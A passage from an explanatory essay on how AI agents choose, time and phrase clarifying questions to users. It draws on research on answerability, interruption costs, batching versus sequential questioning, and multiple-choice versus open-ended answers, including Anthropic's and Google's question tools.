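|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asks for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
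| Asks for the smallest useful piece | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Asks for something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

An agent trying to find a fault might ask the user for the stack trace or the middleware execution order, and either could help. The user can copy the stack trace from the screen, since it is the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes. But someone reporting a bug may never have heard of the middleware execution order, which is the sequence in which hidden parts of the software handle a request.

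These traits are fairly weak tendencies. The median differences between the two groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.11, on a measure where zero means no difference. The paper describes all 60 characteristics as statistically significant, but its appendix does not mark nine of them as significant.

Even for GPT-5, only 37 percent of questions counted as answerable in a later comparison on 250 issues. It asked one user who had reported unwanted spaces in a PDF whether they were explicit spaces or "TeX glue", the stretchable gaps that the typesetting program inserts. Few people reporting such a bug could tell which they were.

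Web search has a similar problem. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 518 queries based on real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and removed details such as dates and places. Seven language models each asked one question about every shortened query. A simulated user answered from the full query, or said "unknown" if the answer wasn't there. Depending on the model, 60 to 70 percent of the replies were "unknown".

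Questions that asked only about a region did worst, at 75 to 87 percent. Many of the full queries had no location in them, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about location in half of its questions. Huang, Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent about to ask such a low-yield question might do better to say nothing or search first.

### Six models and their questions

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the questions that six models from 2025 or earlier asked about shortened versions of the same 500 software issues. The agents had to ask questions, in at most three messages. A simulated user answered from the full issue, or said it didn't have the information if the answer wasn't there.

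| Model | Questions per task | How it tended to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 | In general terms, such as whether any workarounds existed |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.49 | With the same three-question template each time |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 | After reading the code |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 | After reading the code |
| Deepseek-v2 | 4.57 | At once, often about details the user didn't know |
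| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 | At once, including about things it could have found in the code |

To estimate how much the agents learned, the researchers represented the meaning of the task text as a list of numbers, before and after the replies, and measured the distance between the two lists. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 and Qwen 3 Coder 0.179, so Claude obtained almost as much information with a third fewer questions (4.03 versus 6.02, though the paper's summary gives the reduction as half). Llama 3.1, which asked the fewest and vaguest questions, scored 0.101.

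The measure counts any change in meaning, whether or not the new information helps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored nearly the same, 0.136 and 0.135, but Sonnet solved 39.6 percent of the tasks and Haiku 26.8 percent, so they evidently differed in what they could do with the answers.

*Ambig-SWE* attributes the Claude Sonnet models' efficiency to reading the code first and asking only about what they couldn't find there. This is an interpretation of the transcripts, since no experiment compared the same model reading first and asking first. The instructions also told every agent to ask questions before exploring, which may have put models that followed them closely at a disadvantage.

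### Looking before asking

The rule of looking before asking applies to any agent that can open files or search records. In an example from *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use software tools, a user says "return the shirt I bought last week". An agent following the rule would:

1. identify what is missing, which here is the particular shirt;
2. consider where that information might be recorded, such as the user's order history;
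3. look there, without changing anything;
4. go ahead if the search settles the matter, because the user bought only one shirt;
5. ask about whatever is still open, using what it found, if the user bought several.

An agent that skips the search might ask for an order number, which the user would have to look up. After the search, it can ask whether she means the blue shirt or the white one, which she can answer from memory. Searching first removes some questions and makes the remaining ones easier. If the search finds nothing and the user is unlikely to know either, the agent can state an assumption and continue. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* includes a version of this rule in its clarifier's instructions, which forbid questions about data that the agent can retrieve with its tools.

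Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, estimated how often an agent could resolve its uncertainty without asking the user. They had a language model classify 19,022 uncertain steps from simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, and checked the classifications by hand. Tools, company policy or the conversation so far could settle 89.1 percent of the steps, and only the user could settle the rest. In 645 cases, the agent had asked the user for something it could have looked up. These proportions will vary with the work, since a customer-service agent has a database of orders and bookings, while an agent writing a speech may depend on the user for almost everything.

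The same researchers built a system that decides where to look. It guesses five things the user might want and predicts, for each guess, what the agent should do next. It then splits the uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between the guesses + average uncertainty within each guess

Suppose the agent has two equally likely guesses about which quarters the user wants in the quarterly report, fiscal or calendar. If each guess clearly calls for a different data table, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about which table to use. All of it comes from disagreement between the guesses, and only the user can resolve it. Now suppose that, whichever quarters the user wants, the agent considers the same two tables equally likely to be right. The agent still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but all of it lies within the guesses. Asking the user which quarters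 she wants wouldn't help, so the agent should check the tables.

They tested the system on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks:

| Approach | Average success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither asks nor checks separately | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Only asks the user | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Only checks the records | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Chooses between asking and checking | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Choosing between the two gave the best average, though checking alone did very slightly better on the airline tasks. The agent was a small model that failed most tasks under every approach, but the combination also helped two larger models.

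If the guesses disagree enough, this system asks the user before checking anything, because what it should look up may depend on the answer. A customer who wants a "later" flight might mean later that day or later that week, and in one of the paper's examples the agent searched without asking and booked the wrong flight. In the shirt example, the agent can look first because it needs the order history whichever shirt the user means. It makes sense to look first only when the same search would serve every likely reading of the request.

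Asking can also be the better choice when the agent is bad at searching. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user had a list of the files that needed changing, which an agent could in principle work out from the code. Deepseek-v2 solved 13.2 percent of the tasks when it asked for the files and 4.6 percent when it didn't, though these may have been different kinds of task, so asking may not explain the whole gap. Qwen 3 Coder gained nothing from being told which files to change, and searched for them anyway. Real users often won't have such a list, especially if they didn't write the software they want fixed.

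### Answers that aren't written down

The evidence on answerability has a serious weakness because none of the three studies put the questions to people. In all three, a question counts as unanswerable if a particular document doesn't contain the answer, but people know more than they write down. Many programmers could respond to "Run pytest -v and share output" in a minute, but *Asking What Matters* counts it as answerable only if the output is already in the full issue. The measure can also overstate what users can answer, because programmers wrote these issues and someone without their training might not be able to supply the same details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the document contains.

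"Unknown" is also ambiguous in the search study. If the full query has no location, the user may not care about location. A person asked "Which city?" could reply "Anywhere", and the agent would know not to narrow the search, but the agent couldn't learn this from the simulated user's "unknown". On the other hand, simulated users instructed to admit ignorance don't bluff. A person who feels she ought to know the exchange rates might guess, so counting only missing answers leaves out the harm from wrong ones.

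One of the four traits, specificity, is partly built into the method. The GPT-5 judge was instructed to mark generic questions, such as requests for more details, as unanswerable, so the answerable questions were bound to look more specific. The same paper describes generic questions as easy for users to answer, which seems closer to the truth. They are better classed as low-value than as unanswerable, because the answers may not help.

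These problems make the percentages unreliable as estimates of what people can answer, but they weaken the advice itself less. It would be surprising if people found it harder to paste an error message than to explain the internal workings of software they only use.

### Answerable but useless

An agent that chose questions only by how easily the user could answer them would ask very poor ones, because the easiest question to answer is one the user has already answered. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads that a program failed with exit code 1 and then asks for the exit code. The user can certainly answer, but the agent learns nothing. The user can almost certainly answer a question about the title of the quarterly report too, and it might be worth a few seconds of their time, but not if it replaces the question about quarters.

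Defenders of this view can accept the point, because the formula multiplies the two factors, so a question that scores zero on either is worthless. They can use answerability to rule out questions that can't succeed, and value to choose among the rest. The researchers built both conditions into the training of their question-asking model, CLARITI, and it solved fewer tasks when they removed either one.

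## The cases for asking everything at the start and for asking one question at a time

An agent with several questions has to choose whether to ask them all at the start or one at a time.

The simplest argument for asking at the start is that work done on a wrong assumption is lost. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit on what an answer can be worth once the work is under way:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work that already depends on the missing fact)

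Suppose an answer to the question about fiscal or calendar quarters was worth 5 units before the agent began. If 60 percent of the work now depends on a guess about the quarters, the answer is worth at most 2 units, and possibly less, because the agent also has to undo what it got wrong.

How fast the value of asking falls should depend on what is missing. Gulati and colleagues expected a missing goal to cause harm early, because it affects every later step, and a missing data source to cause harm gradually, because it affects only the steps that use the data. They tested this by supplying the missing facts at set points in the work. Missing rules pose a different problem, because an agent may not realise that a rule exists until it has broken it.

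All this favours asking early, but not asking everything at once, since an agent can also ask its questions one at a time before it starts. The case for sending them together depends on how much each extra message burdens the user.

### What interruptions cost people

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They first had 25 people watch recordings of three computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Sixteen students then did the tasks, which were correcting a document, summarising a news clip and finding a publication on a professor's web page. Partway through, a window filled the screen with a paragraph of news, and the student had to choose a headline for it. Depending on the trial, the window appeared between two steps (such as just after a correction), in the middle of a step, at a random moment or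 not at all.

The students rated interruptions in the middle of a step as 56 percent more annoying than interruptions between steps, and they reported 49 percent more frustration and 55 percent more time pressure. None of these ratings was significantly worse after interruptions between steps than after no interruption, although sixteen people are too few to rule out a difference. The timing had no significant effect on how long the students spent on their own tasks.

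Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, most of them German students, play a human resources manager answering emails. Each person answered three sets of twelve. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes with a question about human resources or something else, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The participants rated their stress, frustration and effort from 1 to 20.

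| Interruptions | Minutes on the emails | Stress | Frustration | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| About the same subject | 20.3 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| About another subject | 20.6 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

Not counting the time spent answering the supervisor, people finished the emails faster with interruptions than without, and made no more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurried and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose, and felt more stress as a result.

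Whether a question was about the work in hand or about hot dogs made no significant difference to speed, stress or frustration, so a user's agent can't assume that a question is harmless because it is relevant.

Adamczyk and Bailey found that the timing of an interruption affected people's mood but not their speed, and Mark and colleagues didn't vary the timing. Gulati and colleagues cite both studies, but not quite accurately. They cite the first as showing that timing affects task outcomes, and the second as measuring how long people take to recover from badly timed interruptions. The wider research is mixed. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, say that interruptions typically lead to longer completion times and more errors, whereas Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints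 and Frequencies*, says that they are sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial, depending partly on when they occur. The two experiments that Gulati and colleagues cite do support the claim that interruptions are unpleasant, an effect that an agent's success rate doesn't measure.

Asking at the start avoids most of the disruption, because a user who has just sent a request has finished a step of their own and is still looking at the conversation. Ten minutes later, the user may be in the middle of something else, and most agents cannot detect whether they are.

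### Busy and absent users

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, the 1999 paper with the twelve principles, treats the user's attention as part of the calculation. His example is LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help and chose between doing nothing, asking and going ahead:

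expected value of a choice = p × (value if the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (value if not)

Here are some invented values, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1:

| Choice | If the user wants help | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Go ahead | 1 | 0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if p is below 40 percent, ask if it is between 40 and 75 percent, and go ahead above that. If the user is absorbed in other work, and a question is therefore worth 0.1 less in both columns, asking is best only when p is between 50 and 62.5 percent. If a question is worth 0.2 less, asking is never best.

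If an agent saves a question for later, the user may by then be too busy for the question to be worth asking. The agent then has to guess at something the user would gladly have told it at the start.

The user may also have left. If LookOut got no reply, it apologised and disappeared, after a wait that was longer when it estimated that the user was likely to want help. Giving up did little harm, because the user could still open the calendar by hand. An agent in the middle of a long job can't give up so harmlessly. Someone who orders the quarterly report in the evening and expects it by morning could come back to find a question sent at nine o'clock and no report.

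"The start" is better understood as the point before the agent builds anything that depends on the answers than as the first possible moment. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long emails before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it when an email was long. An agent also needs a little time to look for information before it asks.

### When one answer decides the next question

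The case for asking one question at a time is that each answer helps the agent choose the next question. Suppose the user replies that the quarterly report is for the bank. The agent no longer needs to ask whether the board wants a forecast, but it now needs to ask whether the loan agreement requires particular figures. A list of questions written in advance might have included the first question and missed the second.

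*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) compares plans that fix every step in advance with adaptive plans, which use each result to choose the next step. It likens the advantage of adaptive plans to that of binary search over searching a list from one end.

For example, suppose a user has 15 dated copies of a spreadsheet, and an error may have entered one of them and stayed in every later copy. The agent can't open the copies, so it has to ask the user whether a given copy contains the error. If it asks one question at a time, starting with the eighth copy, each answer can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, and four questions are always enough to find where any error began. If it has to write all its questions in advance, it must ask about all 15 copies, because skipping one could leave two possibilities that it can't tell apart. With 31 copies, it would need five questions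 if it asked them one at a time and 31 if it asked them all at the start.

Choosing each question as it comes might seem to require planning the whole conversation, but Golovin and Krause prove that it often doesn't. Their condition, adaptive submodularity, is a form of diminishing returns:

expected benefit of a question now ≥ expected benefit of the same question after more answers

If this always holds, and no question is expected to do harm, an agent can ask whichever question looks most useful at each point and achieve, on average, at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best adaptive plan could achieve with the same number of questions. Ruling out wrong possibilities, as in the spreadsheet example, meets the condition. The earlier tailored report, which is worthless until two details are right, does not meet it because the first answer makes the second more valuable.

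Adapting each question to earlier answers doesn't always gain much. Golovin and Krause cite a 2008 result by Asadpour and others on problems such as placing a set number of sensors that may fail independently. The best fixed plan achieves at least 63 percent of what the best adaptive plan does. By analogy, an agent with a set number of questions loses only a limited amount by writing them in advance when no answer helps it predict the others. When the aim is to reach a set target with as few sensors as possible, the gap can be very large.

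### From general to specific

The order of questions matters when early answers affect later questions. Funnel questioning starts with general questions and moves to specific ones. For example, the agent would ask who the report is for before asking whether to list individual salespeople, since the first answer may settle the second question.

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask in this order about people's taste in films. They prepared the training examples as follows:

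1. A large model sorts a written profile of someone's tastes under headings such as genre, directors and humour, and ranks the headings from general to specific.
2. It writes questions that would bring out what is in the profile, starting with the most general.
3. A program deletes the answers from the profile one at a time, the most specific first, until nothing is left.
4. At each stage, the program pairs the shortened profile with the question whose answer it has just deleted.

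A smaller model then learns to produce the question from the shortened profile. Because the general answers are removed last, it learns to ask the more specific questions from profiles that contain only general answers. When the profile is empty, it learns to ask about something like genre.

In the test, the trained model began with an empty profile of a simulated user and asked up to ten questions to fill it in. Montazeralghaem and colleagues then scored how much wording the completed profile shared with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model scored 0.68, compared with 0.40 for the same model without the training. The trained model tended to ask about genre and decade first, then directors and visual style, and special effects and humour towards the end.

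This shows that a model can learn the order, but not that the order helps. Montazeralghaem and colleagues didn't try the same questions in a different order or in a single message, and the model may have improved mainly by learning which topics the profiles tend to cover. Many of its questions would make sense whatever the earlier answers were. Someone can name a favourite director without first naming a genre, so an agent could ask about both at once.

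### Three questions or seven

The costs are easier to compare when later questions do depend on earlier ones. As an illustration, suppose the agent needs three yes-or-no answers about the quarterly report, and each answer decides which question comes next:

- Is the report for someone outside the company?
- If so, is it for the bank? If not, is it for the board?
- For the bank, should it cover the terms of the loan? For other outsiders, should it give earnings per share? For the board, should it include a forecast? For other staff, should it show each sales team separately?

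An agent that asks in turn needs three questions. An agent that sends everything at once needs all seven, because it can't know which will apply. If each interruption costs the user s and each question costs q, then:

cost of one batch = s + 7q

cost of asking in turn = 3s + 3q

The batch adds four questions and saves two interruptions, so it saves time only if an interruption takes up more than twice as much time as a question. If a question takes 20 seconds to read and answer, an interruption would have to take up more than 40 seconds.

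The batch grows much faster than the sequence as the number of levels increases:

| Levels | Questions asked in turn | Questions in one batch | Batching is cheaper when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | s > q |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | s > 2q |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | s > 3.7q |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | s > 6.5q |

If the questions don't depend on one another, batching is always better on this measure. Suppose the agent needs to know the currency, the subsidiaries to include and the kind of quarter. The user has to answer all three questions either way, so asking them together reduces the burden from 3s + 3q to s + 3q by avoiding two interruptions.

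The time a user loses to each interruption, s, also changes during the job, which complicates the usual case for asking everything at the start. While the user is still in the conversation, s may be only a few seconds, so batching saves little, and three quick questions in a row take less time than a list of seven. Once the user has turned to other work, s may be several minutes, and the agent should put whatever it still needs into one message.

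These formulas somewhat overstate the time a batch takes, because they count questions that don't apply as if the user had to answer them. A user who reads "If the report is for the bank, should it cover the terms of the loan?" can skip it in a second or two if the report is for the board. If skipping a question takes a quarter as long as answering it, the batch of seven becomes faster than asking one at a time once s exceeds half of q.

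### Asking in rounds

An agent doesn't have to choose between one message and three. It could ask the first question alone, and then send the three that remain on the branch the user has chosen. That takes two interruptions and four questions, or 2s + 4q. With q set to 1, and charging in full for every question again, the three plans compare as follows:

| Cost of an interruption | One batch of seven | Two rounds | Three questions in turn |
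|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Asking in two rounds puts less burden on the user than asking everything at the start or asking one question at a time whenever the burden of an interruption, s, is between q and 3q, where q is the burden of a question. When s is 2q, the other two plans are equally burdensome.

Questions that depend on nothing else can go into the first round without adding an interruption. This gives a workable compromise:

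1. list what is missing, and note which questions matter only after a particular answer;
2. send all the questions that matter whatever the user says in one message;
3. use the answers to drop the questions that no longer apply and to add any new ones;
4. send what is left in a second message, before starting any work that depends on it.

The agent can keep working between rounds of questions, for instance by gathering the sales figures while it waits to hear how to group them.

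A second round isn't worthwhile for every dependent question. Suppose the only dependent question is when the fiscal year begins. Asking it in the first message always adds q to the user's burden. Holding it back adds s + q, but only if the user chooses fiscal quarters. If there is an even chance of that, holding it back adds less on average only when an interruption is less of a burden than a question. The agent should therefore usually write "If fiscal, when does your year begin?" and send everything together. Holding questions back is worthwhile when there are many of them or when few users will need them.

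### Careless answers and abandoned conversations

The formulas assume that the user answers every question properly, regardless of how many there are or how long the exchange takes. Critics of asking everything at once object that a long list encourages people to skip questions or answer without thinking. A careless answer is worse than a skipped one, because the agent will treat it as settled and stop looking for evidence against it. Critics of asking one question at a time object that people may give up if the questions keep coming, particularly if they don't know how many are left.

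Which problem is worse depends on how common each one is. In the seven-question example, suppose, using invented numbers, that people answer a question properly 95 percent of the time when it comes alone and 80 percent of the time when it is one of seven, and that one message in ten never gets a reply. The agent then gets proper answers to all three questions that matter about 63 percent of the time if it asks them in turn and 46 percent of the time if it sends the batch. If three messages in ten get no reply, the figures are 29 and 36 percent, and the batch is better. The real numbers will depend on how many questions people will put up with.

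If the user ignores a batch of questions, the agent learns nothing, but if the user gives up partway through a sequence, the agent still has the first answers. If it began with the general questions, it knows who the report is for and can make reasonable guesses about the rest. This is a practical reason to use the funnel order even when the questions could be asked in any order. Users may also answer only part of a batch, which is a good reason to put the most important question first.

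An agent can reduce both risks by stating the assumption it will make if it gets no reply, such as "I'll use calendar quarters unless you tell me otherwise." The user can then ignore the question without stopping the work. This suits choices that are easy to reverse, like the style of a chart, but before making a payment or sending a report straight to the bank, the agent has to wait for an answer, however long the user takes.

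## The cases for offering options and for leaving the answer open

Besides choosing what to ask and when, an agent has to decide whether to suggest answers. It can ask "Who is the report for?" and let the user reply in their own words, or it can add "The board, the bank or the sales team?"

### Choosing from a list

The main argument for offering options is that people usually find it easier to recognise an answer than to compose one. Someone who can't describe the chart layout they want may know it when they see it. A list also shows what kind of answer the agent needs. A manager who reads "How detailed should the report be?" might wonder whether to reply with a number of pages, a list of headings or a word like "very". She can answer at once if the agent offers a choice between one page and ten pages with tables.

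Offering options also gives the agent a reply it can act on. If it has a template for each kind of reader, a click on "the bank" selects the matching template. If the user types "the usual people" instead, the agent still has to find out who they are.

Finally, offering options lets the asker explain the consequences of each one. A user asked to name a database for a new application may not know what difference the choice makes, but can choose between two options if each comes with a line of explanation. For example, SQLite needs no separate server but lets only one process write at a time, while PostgreSQL lets many write at once but takes more work to run.

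### Question tools in deployed agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion for this purpose. Developers can use the same tool in agents that they build with the company's Agent SDK. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for those developers, describes how it works:

1. Claude, the language model, writes a question, a short heading and some options, each with a label and a description.
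2. The developer's application shows them to the user, and the agent pauses.
3. The user picks an option, or several if the question allows it.
4. The application returns the chosen labels to Claude, which continues the work.

Developers can also have Claude attach a visual mock-up to each option where a picture would help, as with page layouts and colour schemes.

Google's *Ask User Tool* describes the equivalent in Gemini CLI, an agent that people run from a command line. The limits are nearly the same:

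| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in one call | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Options for each question | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Length of the heading | Up to 12 characters | Up to 16 characters |
| Can the user pick several options? | If the question allows it | If the question allows it |
| Open-ended questions | Only as a box beside the options | A separate type of question |

Google's tool also has a yes-or-no type, but questions are multiple choice unless the agent specifies otherwise. Its example of an open-ended question is "What is the name of your new project?", for which a list of options would make little sense. Anthropic's tool has no open-ended type, so an agent that wants an open answer has to ask in an ordinary message or rely on the user to ignore the options.

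Anthropic warns that the options "won't always cover what users want" and advises developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts typed text. This helps when the question is right but the options are wrong. An application can also let the user dismiss the questions and type a general reply, which Claude receives in place of separate answers. This lets the user object that the agent has misunderstood the job.

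Other toolmakers have adopted similar designs. Spring (2026), which makes software for Java developers, offers a portable version of Anthropic's tool, also with two to four options. LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, the instructions for a tool in another agent-building kit, allows open-ended questions and specifies an "Other" choice on every list. These documents show what developers chose to build, but they give no evidence that four options work better than three or six.

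A description field doesn't guarantee a useful description either. In Google's own example, the agent asks which database the user wants and describes SQLite as a "C-library that implements a SQL database engine". That is accurate, but it wouldn't help a user choose if they didn't already know how the two databases differ.

### What a list can leave out

A list can only contain answers the agent has thought of. If the agent asks who the quarterly report is for and offers only the board, the bank and the sales team, a user who needs it for the company's auditors has no correct option to choose.

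The limit of four options makes this worse when there are many possible answers. Choosing one of four equally likely options gives the agent 2 bits of information, and a question that lets the user tick any combination of the four can give it 4 bits. A typed date can pick out any of 365 days in a year, which gives the agent 8.5 bits if all are equally likely. The agent could identify the date with single-choice questions, but it would need at least five, and the user could have typed the date in a few seconds.

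Survey researchers have studied the same choice for decades. In a classic 1979 article, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared open questions with closed ones, which come with a list of answers. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites their article among the work showing that open questions capture knowledge and attitudes that a fixed list can't. The paper is about using language models to simulate public opinion, but it also reviews findings from surveys of people, several of which apply to agents.

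Open questions bring out rare and unexpected answers, so researchers favour them when they don't know the full range of possibilities. They also suit topics with too many possible answers to list, such as a person's occupation.

Researchers have also found that open questions often measure knowledge more accurately, because people have less opportunity to guess. They can also lead more people to say "don't know" or refuse to answer. An agent should often prefer those responses to a guess, though a pollster may find them a nuisance. The sales manager who doesn't know the exchange rates might click the most plausible of three options, but she would have nothing to type into an empty box.

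A list of options can also steer people, both by suggesting which answers are normal and by how it presents them. This probably matters less for facts than for preferences. A user who knows that the company's fiscal year begins in February won't change her mind because the list starts with April. But she may have no view on whether she wants a summary or a detailed report until the agent asks, and then the way it describes the two could determine her choice.

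Steering isn't always harmful. If the user has no preference and the agent knows that banks expect a detailed account, a recommendation saves her from finding that out herself. But the agent can't tell from a click whether she agreed with the recommendation or just accepted it.

The form of the question doesn't always change the overall result. Napolitan News Service (2025) asks American voters which issues matter most, sometimes with a list and sometimes without, and reports that economic issues consistently come top either way. That is reassuring for a pollster, who wants to know what most people think, but an agent needs one particular user's answer. If 2 percent of users want something that isn't on the list, an agent may be completely wrong about them, even though the same omission would make a poll's overall result only slightly wrong.

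Closed questions used to produce answers that were easier to process, but that advantage has also shrunk. A person had to read each open reply and sort it into a category before a computer could do much with it. Napolitan News Service now uses a language model to sort its open replies, and an agent built on such a model can read a typed answer directly.

### Buttons and typed replies

The clearest evidence that options save effort comes from robotics. In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that receives an instruction such as "Find the cabinet" in a building with several cabinets and has to ask questions to work out which one the user means.

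In one of their studies with people, 20 participants looked at a picture of an object and answered a robot's questions about it. In one session they clicked "yes", "no" or "don't know", and in the other they typed a reply of any length. Each participant did both sessions for five objects and said after each pair which way of answering was more comfortable.

| | Buttons | Typed replies |
|---|---|---|
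| Median time to answer a question | 2.69 seconds | 9.25 seconds |
| Paired sessions in which people preferred it | 96 | 4 |
| Participants who mostly preferred it | 20 | 0 |

Every participant answered faster with the buttons. The difference is large enough that the small sample hardly matters, but the study's conditions suited buttons. The picture stayed on the screen, so people could look up the answer to every question, and "yes", "no" and "don't know" covered everything they might need to say. They also had no stake in whether the robot found the object, and no reasons or constraints of their own to explain.

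Of the 540 typed replies, all in Korean, 89 percent had at most three words, and the median was one word. But in the researchers' other experiments, the simulated user answered a robot's question about the colour of a cabinet with a paragraph about the finish, the grain and the way the surface reflected light. Experiments that measure the burden of open-ended questions by the length of simulated replies will therefore overstate it.

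Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the robot found the right object, this time with the simulated user. Their system first collects several candidates, then asks yes-or-no questions that divide them, such as whether there is a red box nearby. It succeeded in 23.7 percent of searches, with an average of 2.2 questions. A version that collected candidates the same way but asked open-ended questions about each one succeeded in 17.5 percent, with an average of 4.1 questions.

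The yes-or-no form can't account for all of the first system's advantage, because that system also chose its questions by comparing the candidates, while the second asked about each candidate separately. A robot could compare its candidates and then ask an open-ended question about what distinguishes them, such as "What is next to the cabinet?"

Wrong answers also affected the yes-or-no system more than the open-ended one. When the researchers reversed one answer in five, the yes-or-no system's success rate fell from 23.7 to 17.1 percent, which erased nearly all of its lead. The open-ended version's rate fell only from 17.5 to 16.9 percent. A wrong "no" can rule out the right object for good, whereas a written description with one wrong detail still contains others that help. Replacing one answer in five with "I don't know" lowered the yes-or-no system's success rate only to 21.2 percent,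 which is a good reason to include "I don't know" in any list of options where the user might otherwise guess.

Even a yes-or-no answer can be ambiguous. In 35 of the 134 searches where the system wrongly ruled out the right object, the simulated user's answer conflicted with the judgment of a second language model that looked at the same picture. Whether a cabinet is "light brown", for example, depends on who is looking. The agent receives only a "yes" or "no", so it can't tell whether the user hesitated.

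### Answers in people's own words

Writing takes longer than clicking, but it doesn't always feel like more work. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen. The participants watched videos of the robot fetching things for a meal and gave their preferences about its speed, how often it should notify them, and how far away it should stay. Each of them did this in three ways, in varying order:

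| Method | What people did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise choices | Picked the better of two robot configurations, again and again | Stopped at 30 min |
| Free language | Said or typed what they thought of each phase of the task | 6 min 16 s |

The pairwise method needed 153 choices to cover everything, but participants had made only about 41 when the researchers stopped it after half an hour. Each choice may have been easy, but there were far too many.

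The participants then rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard scale that covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people feel they did. Free language scored better than pairwise choices on every part. It took about two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but people found it less demanding mentally and physically and felt they had done better. On average, they reported slightly more effort and frustration than with the questionnaire, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who was still tired from the pairwise choices.

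With ten people, the differences between free language and the questionnaire could easily be chance. The pairwise method is also a poor model of what agents do, since no deployed agent would ask 153 questions when it could pick a few useful ones. It is fairer to conclude that a short list of options and a free reply can both be easy, and that options lose their advantage when the agent needs many of them to cover what one sentence could express. Free language also let participants decide how much to say, and their replies ranged from 4 to 226 words.

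Being able to speak may also explain part of the contrast with the robot study by Kwon and colleagues. Their participants had to type, while some of Shankar and colleagues' participants could talk. How much effort an open answer takes depends partly on the device, and someone with a small phone keyboard may prefer buttons for a question they would gladly answer aloud.

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, looked at what people gain from thinking about an answer. People recruited through a social media advertisement asked for a short document, such as a letter or a memo, and a language model asked them three questions. The system then wrote one document using their answers and another using only the original request, and showed them both documents side by side without saying which was which.

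Sixty-five people completed 71 of these comparisons. They preferred the document based on their answers in 41 cases and the other document in 25, with no preference in 5, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. In about half of the cases, people then revised one or both documents with further instructions, and after that the preference was no longer statistically significant (18 to 13, with 5 undecided). For these users, the questions may mainly have replaced some later corrections.

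In a survey at the end, 74 percent agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. One person wrote that the questions would have been valuable "even if I were still writing the letter myself". Tix concludes that users got more from thought-provoking, open-ended questions than from simple requests for information. In an earlier pilot study, the system had sometimes asked for details such as the user's name or organisation. People didn't value these questions because they could fill in the details afterwards.

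This evidence favours questions that invite thought, but it doesn't show that a blank text box is better than a list of options. People typed every answer in the study, including any simple facts, so Tix compared kinds of question, not ways of answering. A list can also prompt thought. Someone writing to a friend after a twenty-year silence (one of the requests in the study) might not have considered proposing a meeting until they saw it listed.

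Some people had more to say than the questions covered, though, and after answering they used a comment box to suggest other questions the system could have asked or to give it further instructions.

GATE, the 2023 project by Belinda Li and others, used both yes-or-no and open-ended questions. Its finding about unanticipated aspects of a task covers both types of question, so it isn't evidence for preferring either.

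### One question in three forms

Suppose a sales manager wants the quarterly report for the bank, without the northern division, which the company is about to sell. The agent doesn't know about the bank or the planned sale, and asks who the report is for.

| Form | What the agent asks | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Who is the report for?" | She may reply, "The bank, but leave out the northern division because we're selling it." | She has to write a reply, and if she is in a hurry it may be vague. |
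| Options | "Who is the report for: the board, the bank or the sales team?" | She clicks "the bank", and the agent knows which template to use. | She has no prompt to mention the sale, and a user who wanted the report for the auditors would be stuck. |
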